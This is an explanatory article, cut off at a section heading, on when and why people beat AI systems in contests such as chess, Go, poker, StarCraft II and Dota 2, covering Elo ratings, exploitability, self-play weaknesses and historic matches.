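# Human advantages over AI systems in adversarial and competitive settings

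## What a human advantage is and how it is measured

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems play each other at chess, Go, poker and video games, enter the same programming and hacking competitions, bargain with each other, and attack or defend the same computer networks. AI systems now win many of these contests by a wide margin, but people still do better in some. A human advantage is a repeatable tendency of people to do better than an AI system in a stated contest, under stated rules, time and resources. Without those conditions, "people beat AI" has no definite meaning, because changing any one of them can reverse the result.

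### Fixing the terms of a contest

Whether people have an advantage over AI in competitive programming depends a lot on the conditions. AtCoder, a Japanese organiser of programming contests, brings about a dozen of the world's best programmers to Tokyo each year for its finals. In the heuristic division, they compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) recounts how the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in that division in 2025, after ten hours. In 2026 OpenAI's system easily won the division's two-day final. It also solved all five problems in the separate algorithmic division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's heuristic score, so they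 might draw level in a week-long contest.

More time can help AI systems too. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, write training tasks for other models. One agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. Comparing people with that agent at the 45-minute limit would have shown the effect of the limit more than the agent's ability.

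Smaller rules also matter. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* set a five-minute wait between submissions and allowed none between 22:00 and 08:00. The wait limits how much a very fast contestant can use the scoreboard for trial and error. The effect of the overnight ban depends on whether the machine may keep computing while the people sleep.

Whether humans have an advantage also depends on which people are compared with the AI system. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it used a lot of computing power, which was not among those limits, to generate and refine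 many candidate solutions. The contestants were the best secondary-school programmers in the world, which is a high standard but a different one from the Tokyo finals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a much lower standard, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI system can exceed one of these standards and fall short of another, which is why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats any claim of "human-level" performance as relative to the benchmark and to the people sampled.

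In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) sorted the ways in which a game between a person and a machine can be uneven. The two may receive different information (a list of every object in the game, or only what is on the screen) and may act through different means and at different speeds. They may have practised for different lengths of time or had different access to reference material such as opening books. They also differ in computing power, and only the person gets nervous or tired. Common sense usually favours the person, who knows without being told that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding. Canaan and colleagues concluded that a completely fair match would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a human. That is a good reason to state which differences the rules of each contest allowed, rather than look for a perfectly fair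 match.

The definition requires an advantage to be repeatable because a single win, by a human or an AI, can be misleading. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI beat 804 people to win a four-hour AtCoder contest, using about $1,300 of computing. The Russian outlet CNews also reported, in *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), that the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and that its overall rating matched only 66th place among active users.

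### Average performance and the Elo rating

The usual summary of many results is an Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. From two players' ratings one can compute the score to expect between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the ratings are equal, D is zero and the expected score is 50%. If the player is 400 points ahead, D is −400 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^−1) = 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. Over 100 games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

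Real results differ a little from the formula's predictions. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a table based on a slightly different curve, in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score 92%. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* examined 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart and found that the favourites scored 88.2%. Ratings are also specific to the pool of players and the kind of game that produced them. FIDE rates a standard game involving a player at 2400 or above only if both sides have at least 120 minutes for 60 moves, so such a rating is a poor guide to three-minute chess. When one side wins nearly every game, playing more games on equal terms gives little information about the size of the gap. This is one reason for handicap matches, where the weaker side gets a head start, such as extra stones in Go.

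A deeper limit is that Elo gives each player a single number. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no three ratings can represent this, because A's would have to be both higher and lower than C's. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) develops a richer score that handles such cycles, but the resulting ranking is harder to read. Cycles matter in contests between people and machines because a program can beat every grandmaster and still lose to a much weaker player who knows how to exploit it.

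### Worst-case performance and exploitability

A system's average performance is how well it does against ordinary opponents, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Game theorists can measure worst-case performance exactly in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. This is how much more the best possible opponent gains against that fixed strategy than it would against perfect play.

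In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and never changes those odds.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best reply, because any mixture of the three moves can earn only a weighted average of the last column. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 points a round, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds. The player's average result against these three opponents is still exactly 0, the same as that of an unexploitable player who picks each move a third of the time. Of these two measures, only the worst case distinguishes the two players. Always playing paper is also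 risky for the opponent, who loses a full point a round if the player notices and switches to scissors.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both average score and exploitability for 43 programs, most of them from tournaments held around 2000, in games of 1,000 rounds. Phasenbott won 232 points a game on average and Biopic won 196, but Phasenbott lost 112 points a game to its worst opponent in the pool, while Biopic lost only 37 to its own. Which program is better therefore depends on the opponents. Greenberg, the winner of the second tournament, averaged 288 points with a worst loss of under 4, so a program can achieve a high average without being highly exploitable. However, a player that is hard to exploit often fails to take advantage of weak play. In *Approximate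 Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a nearly unexploitable program played a weak one at Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and won only 30% of what it could have won.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues point out that the number would not be much use in chess anyway, because a strong program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest asking how hard the exploit is to find. To test this, they trained an attacker against their own chess program, saved at several stages of its training. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none of the versions saved at 100,000 steps or later. They attribute this to the attacker never winning a game against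 the later versions, which left it nothing to learn from, so those versions may still have had weaknesses. People looking for a program's weaknesses face the same search with far fewer games to learn from, and they must then play the winning line themselves.

### Self-play and the holes it can leave

Many of the strongest game programs are trained by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and each new version learns to beat the last. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this method assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version favours rock, the next learns to favour paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again, so three rounds of training return the program to where it began.

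Balduzzi and colleagues proved that a broad class of two-player games splits into a part where strength works like a rating and a part made of cycles. Most games have both parts. Self-play is good at improving a program in the first part, which is why it produces programs that beat nearly everyone. In the cyclic part, a program can stay weak against a style of play that its copies never tried. The attack on superhuman Go programs that researchers published in 2022 exploited a weakness of this sort.

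### Three explanations of human success, and leverage

One explanation of why people sometimes win is that they find and exploit a weakness in an opponent that does not learn from its losses during the contest. If this is the source of a human advantage, the advantage from a particular trick should last only until the opponent is retrained. Retraining may leave or create other weaknesses, but people would keep an edge only if they could find new tricks as fast as developers fixed the old weaknesses.

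Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words or rules. People who ride bicycles cannot explain how they stay upright, and written instructions will not keep a beginner from falling. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in the 1960s by saying that we know more than we can tell. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write every rule a machine followed, but a machine that learns from examples does not need written rules. If people's advantage comes from tacit knowledge, it should shrink once machines learn from examples, and soonest where examples are plentiful.

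Judgement is deciding what matters, what to try and whether to trust a result when no rule or quick feedback settles it. A homeowner with three conflicting opinions about a damp wall has to decide whom to believe and what to repair first, and may not find out for years whether the choice was right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that lacked something like this judgement. It considered six approaches to a research problem and ruled out all of them within 14 hours, then never revised its solution approach, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) include knowing when one is wrong among the remaining human strengths, though much of their evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025 and they note that the human lead has been shrinking. If the human advantage comes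 from judgement, it should last where feedback is slow or absent, because a machine has little to train on there.

Leverage, by contrast, is control over something the other side needs, such as hardware, permission, money or the rules, regardless of either side's skill. A parent who is losing to a child at a video game can switch off the console and get the outcome they want without being any better at the game. Leverage lasts as long as the control does, and a result that depends on it is not evidence for any of the three explanations.

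These explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice. The human lead in AtCoder's heuristic final disappeared within a year. Tacit knowledge could explain this if the finalists had relied on a feel for promising approaches that machines then learned from examples. Judgement could explain it equally well, because a programming contest scores each submission, and quick feedback should erode a lead based on judgement. Separating the two explanations requires tasks that have plenty of examples but where it takes a long time to find out whether an answer was good.

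## 1954 to 2016: expert intuition against calculation in chess and Go

Psychologists compared expert judgement with mechanical rules well before computers could play passable chess. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. The experts judged each case themselves, while the formulas added up a few facts with fixed weights. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well. One formula that used only a student's school rank and aptitude-test score predicted first-year university grades about as accurately as counsellors who also had an interview and personality tests.

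The result has held up. By 1996, at most 5% of 136 studies comparing expert and statistical prediction favoured the expert, according to a preface Meehl added that year, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, also credits him with a careful analysis of how clinicians reason.

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person sees at once that this one matters. However, experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find exceptions too often, and their extra corrections do more harm than good.

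People also supplied some of the formulas' inputs. In a study of psychiatric patients given shock therapy, the formula easily beat the hospital staff, but many of its inputs were psychiatrists' ratings of their own impressions of the patients. Meehl's evidence therefore counts much more against people's ability to combine information than against their ability to notice things, where the philosophers who defended expert intuition placed the human advantage.

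### Polanyi and Dreyfus on what experts know

Michael Polanyi's best-known work on tacit knowledge is *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), but he had already explained how he thought it worked in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and will miss if he looks at the bat instead. In Polanyi's account, experts cannot list the details they rely on because they know them only through the whole they form. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but Polanyi noted that even a real photograph may not be enough to identify someone. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

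Polanyi thought people pick up such knowledge from examples and practice. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to recognise it at the bedside. He also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which preceded an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. They had learned from feedback without a rule they could state, much as machines would later acquire skill.

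In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) pointed out in *What Computers Can't Do* that in 1960 the program Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He blamed the way programs "count out", or list possible moves and the replies to them. A strong player first "zeroes in" on the part of the board that matters and only then starts counting. MacHack, the best program of the late 1960s, once examined 26,000 alternatives before making a move, while a person can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus also cited the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who had shown players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters did so perfectly, and weaker players did much worse.

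Dreyfus argued against the possibility that an expert's brain also counts out moves, only fast and unconsciously. If unconscious counting were good enough to find an undefended rook, he said, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting at that point. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that a machine could never zero in on promising moves, because a machine might learn to pick them out from examples.

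Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a related objection in a long reply written in the 1960s, which Daily Papert reproduces in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. MacHack also beat Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett telling the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess because they lacked intuition. Dreyfus's 1972 book makes a weaker claim. It puts chess and Go among activities that are "in principle reproducible" by a computer but too complex to work through completely, and it treats how far programs could get as an empirical question. Dreyfus did expect them to stall, and he was wrong about chess. He was firmer about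 activities without fixed rules, such as understanding ordinary language, which he thought no program of the existing kind could master.

Dreyfus was writing about programs that followed explicit rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared that approach with a rival that had equally old roots and used computers to model networks of brain cells. They had more sympathy for the network approach, but doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it had human needs and a human body.

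### How chess programs searched, and what they missed

Chess programs became strong by counting out, which Dreyfus had thought would not be enough. Such a program builds a tree of possible moves, replies and further moves to some fixed depth. It scores each final position, mostly by adding up the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5, a queen 9), with adjustments for factors such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

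A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the answer. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions. Further gains came from faster hardware and better ordering of moves.

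The search still has to stop somewhere, and the scoring can be badly wrong at that point. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the best-known failure of this kind the horizon effect in the 1970s. Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one side), and its bishop is trapped and will be captured on the sixth. The program calculates a loss of 3 points. If it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the loss of the bishop moves to the eighth half-move, beyond the search. The program now calculates a loss of only 1 point, so it gives up the pawn. It may do the same on its next turn. When it has no more pawns to offer, it loses the bishop anyway, and if it has given up two pawns, it is down 5 points instead of 3. Programmers reduced the problem by searching further wherever captures were still possible,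 but they could not remove it.

Fortresses cause a different sort of error. In a fortress, the weaker side's pieces block every way in, so the stronger side cannot use its extra material. A person can see that the stronger side will never make progress, but a program that counts pieces keeps reporting a winning advantage however far it searches. The weakness persisted in programs that learned to score positions themselves. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes a 2018 match between an American grandmaster and a program that had learned chess only by playing itself. Tang lost all six of the slower games. With one minute each per game, he drew three of eight by building fortresses and moving back and forth until the game was drawn under the rules, in one case on move 170.

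People had better winning chances against chess programs in closed positions. When pawns block each other across the board, there are few captures to calculate, and a plan may take 15 or 20 moves to have any effect. Most branches of a program's search then end with the same pieces on the board and nearly the same score, so small adjustments in the scoring decide its move. A person can work out where the pieces ought to be in 20 moves and play towards that.

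### A closed position worked through

Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, gave a clear demonstration of a human advantage over a chess program in New York in November 2003, in the third game of a match against X3D Fritz. Chess players name squares by a letter for the column, a to h, and a number for the row, counted from White's side. After 12 moves, Kasparov's white pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 stood directly in front of Fritz's black pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4, so none of the eight could advance.

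White had more room on the left, and its obvious plan was to attack the poorly supported black pawn on a5. Fritz, playing Black, could have advanced its pawn from f7 to f5 and then f4, which would have opened lines towards the white king on the right. Any strong club player would have known to do this, but the benefit came far more moves ahead than Fritz could calculate, and its scoring did not make up for that. Fritz instead moved a bishop from e7 to d6 on move 14 and back again on move 15.

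Kasparov took the a5 pawn on move 16. He then walked his king to the left, behind his own pawns, where Black could not attack it, and advanced his a-pawn until it opened a way into Black's position on move 29. Fritz's f-pawn never moved. Its operators resigned after 45 moves, when White's pieces were breaking through on the left and Black's could not defend.

Kasparov knew how Fritz would go wrong and chose an opening that led to those mistakes. His win fits the explanation that people succeed by exploiting an opponent's fixed weakness. It also took judgement about long plans, which he needed to exploit Fritz's aimless play. The approach was hard to repeat, though. Kasparov had lost the second game after blundering in a more open position, and the match ended 2–2.

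### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov had used a similar approach against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. Deep Blue won the first game of their first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at the normal slow speed of tournament chess. Kasparov adapted and won the match 4–2. In the last game, he gained space on the left until, on move 30, his pawn reached b6 and forced Deep Blue's bishop back to b8, where it shut in the rook on a8. Neither piece moved again, so Deep Blue effectively played the remaining 13 moves without them.

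Over the next year, IBM's team designed new chips that scored many more features of a position, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine to find its weaknesses. The 1997 version examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had no recent games of the new version to study, and the rules let the team adjust the program between games. This made anti-computer play harder, because it depends on the opponent staying the same.

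Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, in New York in May 1997. Near the end, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), reports that the cause was a bug that made the program choose more or less at random when it couldn't settle on a move. Kasparov and his assistants concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated some 20 moves ahead and found that the obvious alternative lost.

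In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made quiet moves that left Kasparov with no counterplay. He had counted on the machine to take material whenever it could, and he came to suspect that a strong human player was helping it. He then resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn by checking the white king endlessly. He had not looked hard for the draw, apparently because he assumed a machine playing so well would not have allowed one. He was badly shaken when his team told him about it the next day.

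Three draws followed. In the sixth game Kasparov chose a defence that invited White to sacrifice a knight for a long attack. Programs of the time usually kept the knight, because they could not calculate far enough to see the attack succeed. Deep Blue sacrificed it at once and won in 19 moves, taking the match 3½–2½. The program had not calculated the sacrifice; Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster on IBM's team, said years later that the team had added the move to its stored openings on the morning of the game.

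Kasparov's beliefs about Deep Blue helped him in 1996 but hurt him in 1997, when he overestimated the machine after the first two games and underestimated it before the last. A player who relies on a machine's weaknesses has to know which ones remain, and six games gave him little chance to find out. Six games were also too few to show which side was stronger. Deep Blue won by one point, and IBM retired it without a rematch.

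Later matches showed the computers' advantage more clearly. The English grandmaster Michael Adams, then among the world's top ten, lost 5½–½ to the computer Hydra in 2005. In 2006 the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. Players still used anti-computer tactics as a stunt in very fast games. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest program, in 271 moves by blocking the position completely and shuffling his pieces. Rybka evaluated its position as better, so it gave up material to avoid a draw by the 50-move rule (50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move), and it lost.

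### People and engines on the same side

If engines were better at calculation and people at long-term planning, a team of both should have beaten either alone. Kasparov tried this in 1998, when he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. The engines had removed most of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, and any advantage he had in planning was not enough to win the match.

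From 2005 the chess website Playchess ran "freestyle" tournaments, which were open to any mixture of people and engines. Several grandmasters entered the first one with engines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who were rated 1685 and 1398 and used three ordinary computers. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about 0.5% against a grandmaster rated 2600, so chess knowledge probably doesn't explain their win. They were good at running the engines. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position, and when the programs disagreed, they made them search deeper. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players with a good working method could beat strong players with a worse one.

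This counts as judgement, and for a few years it gained players points, though fewer as engines improved. In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kevin Kelly reports that human–engine teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and unaided engines won 42. Those totals mean little without the number of entrants of each kind, but they suggest that any remaining lead was small. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every top-level game is now a draw, because engines rarely make a mistake that matters and so leave people little to correct.

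### AlphaGo and the one human win

Humans kept their advantage longer in Go than in chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, but scoring a position was a worse problem for programmers. Chess players can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, but in Go every stone has the same value. Strong players judge a position by its shape, often without being able to say why one shape is better than another.

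DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, got around this with neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples. For its Go program, AlphaGo, it first trained a "policy" network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until the network could predict the human move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second, "value" network learned from the results of self-play games to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to help score the positions it reached.

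In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Its best-known move, move 37 of the second game, was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention allowed only the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, recalling that Go players watching thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. The move turned out to be excellent, and professionals now treat the idea as part of normal play.

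Lee won the fourth game. He took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, so the game depended on whether he could break into it. His 78th move wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during the game that AlphaGo made the mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate did not fall until around move 87.

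The way AlphaGo shared out its search helps to explain the error. At each step it followed the move with the highest total of

average result so far + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has been through the position, and n is the number of times it has tried that move. The second part of the formula is a bonus for likely moves that the search has not tried much. Suppose N is 10,000. A move with a P of 40% that the search has tried 3,999 times gets a bonus of 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 4,000, or 0.05. A move with a P of 1 in 10,000 that it has never tried gets 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, also 0.05. If their average results are equal, the search is only now due to try the unlikely move for the first time. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing Lee's 78th move at about 1 in 10,000. Its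 search had therefore hardly explored what would happen next.

Professionals later found a reply that would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so Lee's move worked because AlphaGo was unprepared for it. Once behind, AlphaGo played odd moves that could succeed only if Lee overlooked something obvious, which he was never going to do. It chose them because it was built to maximise its chance of winning and every sound move led to a loss. As in the horizon effect, these moves delayed the loss and made the position worse.

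Lee had found a real weakness but could not exploit it on demand. He said afterwards that AlphaGo seemed to struggle more with the black stones and with unexpected moves. He still asked to play Black in the last game, which gave AlphaGo the white stones, and he lost. Around the turn of the year, an improved version won 60 online games against leading professionals and lost none. Lee's single win is therefore not a human advantage, although in 2022 researchers found a repeatable way to beat superhuman Go programs.

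### Machines with skill that nobody wrote down

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem that Go posed for programmers, who cannot write instructions for a task that nobody knows how to describe. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, he argued that computers had for this reason replaced people mainly in tasks that follow explicit procedures, taking over much bookkeeping but little cleaning or managing. Engineers could get around the paradox, he wrote, by simplifying the surroundings until a rule-following machine can cope, as in a factory, or by letting a machine learn from examples. He was cautious about machine learning, which he found sometimes astonishingly accurate, usually mediocre and occasionally baffling.

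AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later. Its developers had never written down how to judge a shape on the board, and no Go professional could have told them. The policy network learned the skill from records of human games, much as Polanyi's medical students learned at the bedside. Even without search, using only the policy network to choose moves, AlphaGo won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best publicly available Go programs.

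DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, then removed the need for human examples by starting with only the rules and learning through self-play. According to Silver, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones of its own. Professionals now study these new sequences. They can copy the moves but have to work out the reasons themselves, because AlphaGo Zero could not explain its choices.

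This weakened the view that tacit knowledge protects people from machines, but it supported much of what Dreyfus had said about expertise. He had argued that good play requires a way of zeroing in on promising moves before calculating. AlphaGo's policy network did this, and the program examined thousands of times fewer positions against Lee than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Programs with such networks still needed to calculate, however. Tang's only win against Leela came in a game with 15 seconds a side, when the program spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen to a simple trick. Lichess found that Leela's network had given the losing move a 90% probability of being right and the winning reply only 10%. The organisers estimated that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented the mistake.

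Go also suited this kind of learning unusually well. Every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, needing little besides computing power. AlphaGo's success left open whether machines would also learn judgement in work such as management, where feedback is slow. Researchers only began to test that directly in the 2020s.

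## 2017 to 2026: strong players against self-taught programs in poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Generals.io

Chess and Go players see the whole position, but poker players cannot see each other's cards, and players of most strategy video games see only the parts of the map near their own units. Hidden information seemed likely to help people, because bluffing and reading an opponent seem to depend on tacit knowledge. It also made the methods behind Deep Blue and AlphaGo much less useful, because a program cannot score a position properly without knowing what the opponent holds.

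Bluffing adds a further difficulty, because whether it is right to bluff with one bad hand depends on how often the player bluffs with others. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, cite such dependencies as a reason these games have been hard for AI. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player bets another $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent can beat only the worthless hand, and must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling earns (1/3 × $200) − (2/3 × $100), or nothing on average. If half the bets are bluffs, each call earns $50 on average. If none are, the opponent can always fold, and the strong hands win nothing extra.

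A player who bluffs exactly a third of the time here gives the opponent nothing to exploit. In an equilibrium, the whole game is balanced this way, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has zero exploitability, so a program that plays one can ignore its opponents' habits, and opponents gain nothing by studying how the program plays.

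### Poker programs that approximate an equilibrium

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, approximated an equilibrium for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It first played against itself in a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes. For each decision, it added up how much more it would have won with each alternative, then chose the alternatives with the highest totals more often. A program's latest strategy can cycle under this method, as in rock-paper-scissors, but its average strategy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

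Earlier poker programs rounded an unusual bet to the nearest size in their simplified version of the game, so professionals could gain by betting amounts that the programs handled badly. In the later betting rounds, Libratus instead recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand using the actual bet. It still rounded some early bets, but each night it calculated responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

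Four professionals played 120,000 hands of poker against the program Libratus over 20 days in January 2017 and compared notes on its weaknesses each evening. All four lost, by a combined total of about $1.77 million in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). That is a huge margin at this level. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, said that whenever they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Two years earlier, professionals had finished ahead of Claudico, a program from the same university, over 80,000 hands.

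Libratus also bet in ways that people had not considered. Dharna and colleagues mention its aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not then part of top-level play. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, extended the approach to six players. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player anything, but Pluribus still won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. Its strategy was fixed and it kept the same alias for all 12 days, so the professionals could track its play, but they did not find a way to beat it.

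### AlphaStar and MaNa's win

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a mostly hidden map. The game has far too many possible actions for the poker method. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a "league" of different versions of itself, some of which learned specifically to beat others. League training should remove the weaknesses that these versions find, but not those that only a person would think of testing.

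In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each in private matches. They faced a different version from the league in each game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be missing from the next.

MaNa won a single live game against a new version of AlphaStar in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base in a transport. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army back, and MaNa lifted his units out before it arrived, then sent them in again once it left. A good human player would have left a few units at home and attacked with the rest. AlphaStar kept marching back and forth while MaNa built an army that could beat it.

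MaNa found and used a weakness within one game, but one win does not show that he could have repeated it. The new version had also trained for only a week, with limits on what it could see. A later version reached the top league on the game's public ladder in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players, but still below the best professionals.

### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI's program for Dota 2 also lost its first live matches against professionals. In this game, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with special abilities. The program, OpenAI Five, learned without records of human play (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how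 to beat earlier styles. The developers also varied the heroes, their items and their starting strength to expose it to more situations. They allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes in matches and used scripts, rather than the network, to choose what to buy.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators and former professionals twice. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that the human team did better in the second game by using what it had learned in the first. When one player blocked a bot's escape route, the bot stood still until it died, and the bots often failed to stop opponents who escaped by turning invisible. The human team won a third game after the audience chose the bots' heroes.

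Four days later, the professional players of Team Secret lost their first game to OpenAI Five in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main annual tournament. All five human wins that August took over 35 minutes, while the program's three wins took under 25. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions sought large group fights and had no way to recover if they fell behind, so they did badly when opponents avoided early fights.

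Further training removed this advantage. From October until April 2019, the program won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. The last two were against OG, the reigning champions, who had only those games in which to find a weakness. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher, noted that one ranking placed OG only 11th at the time, but he saw no reason why the program could not beat the leading teams too with more training.

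### The public Arena

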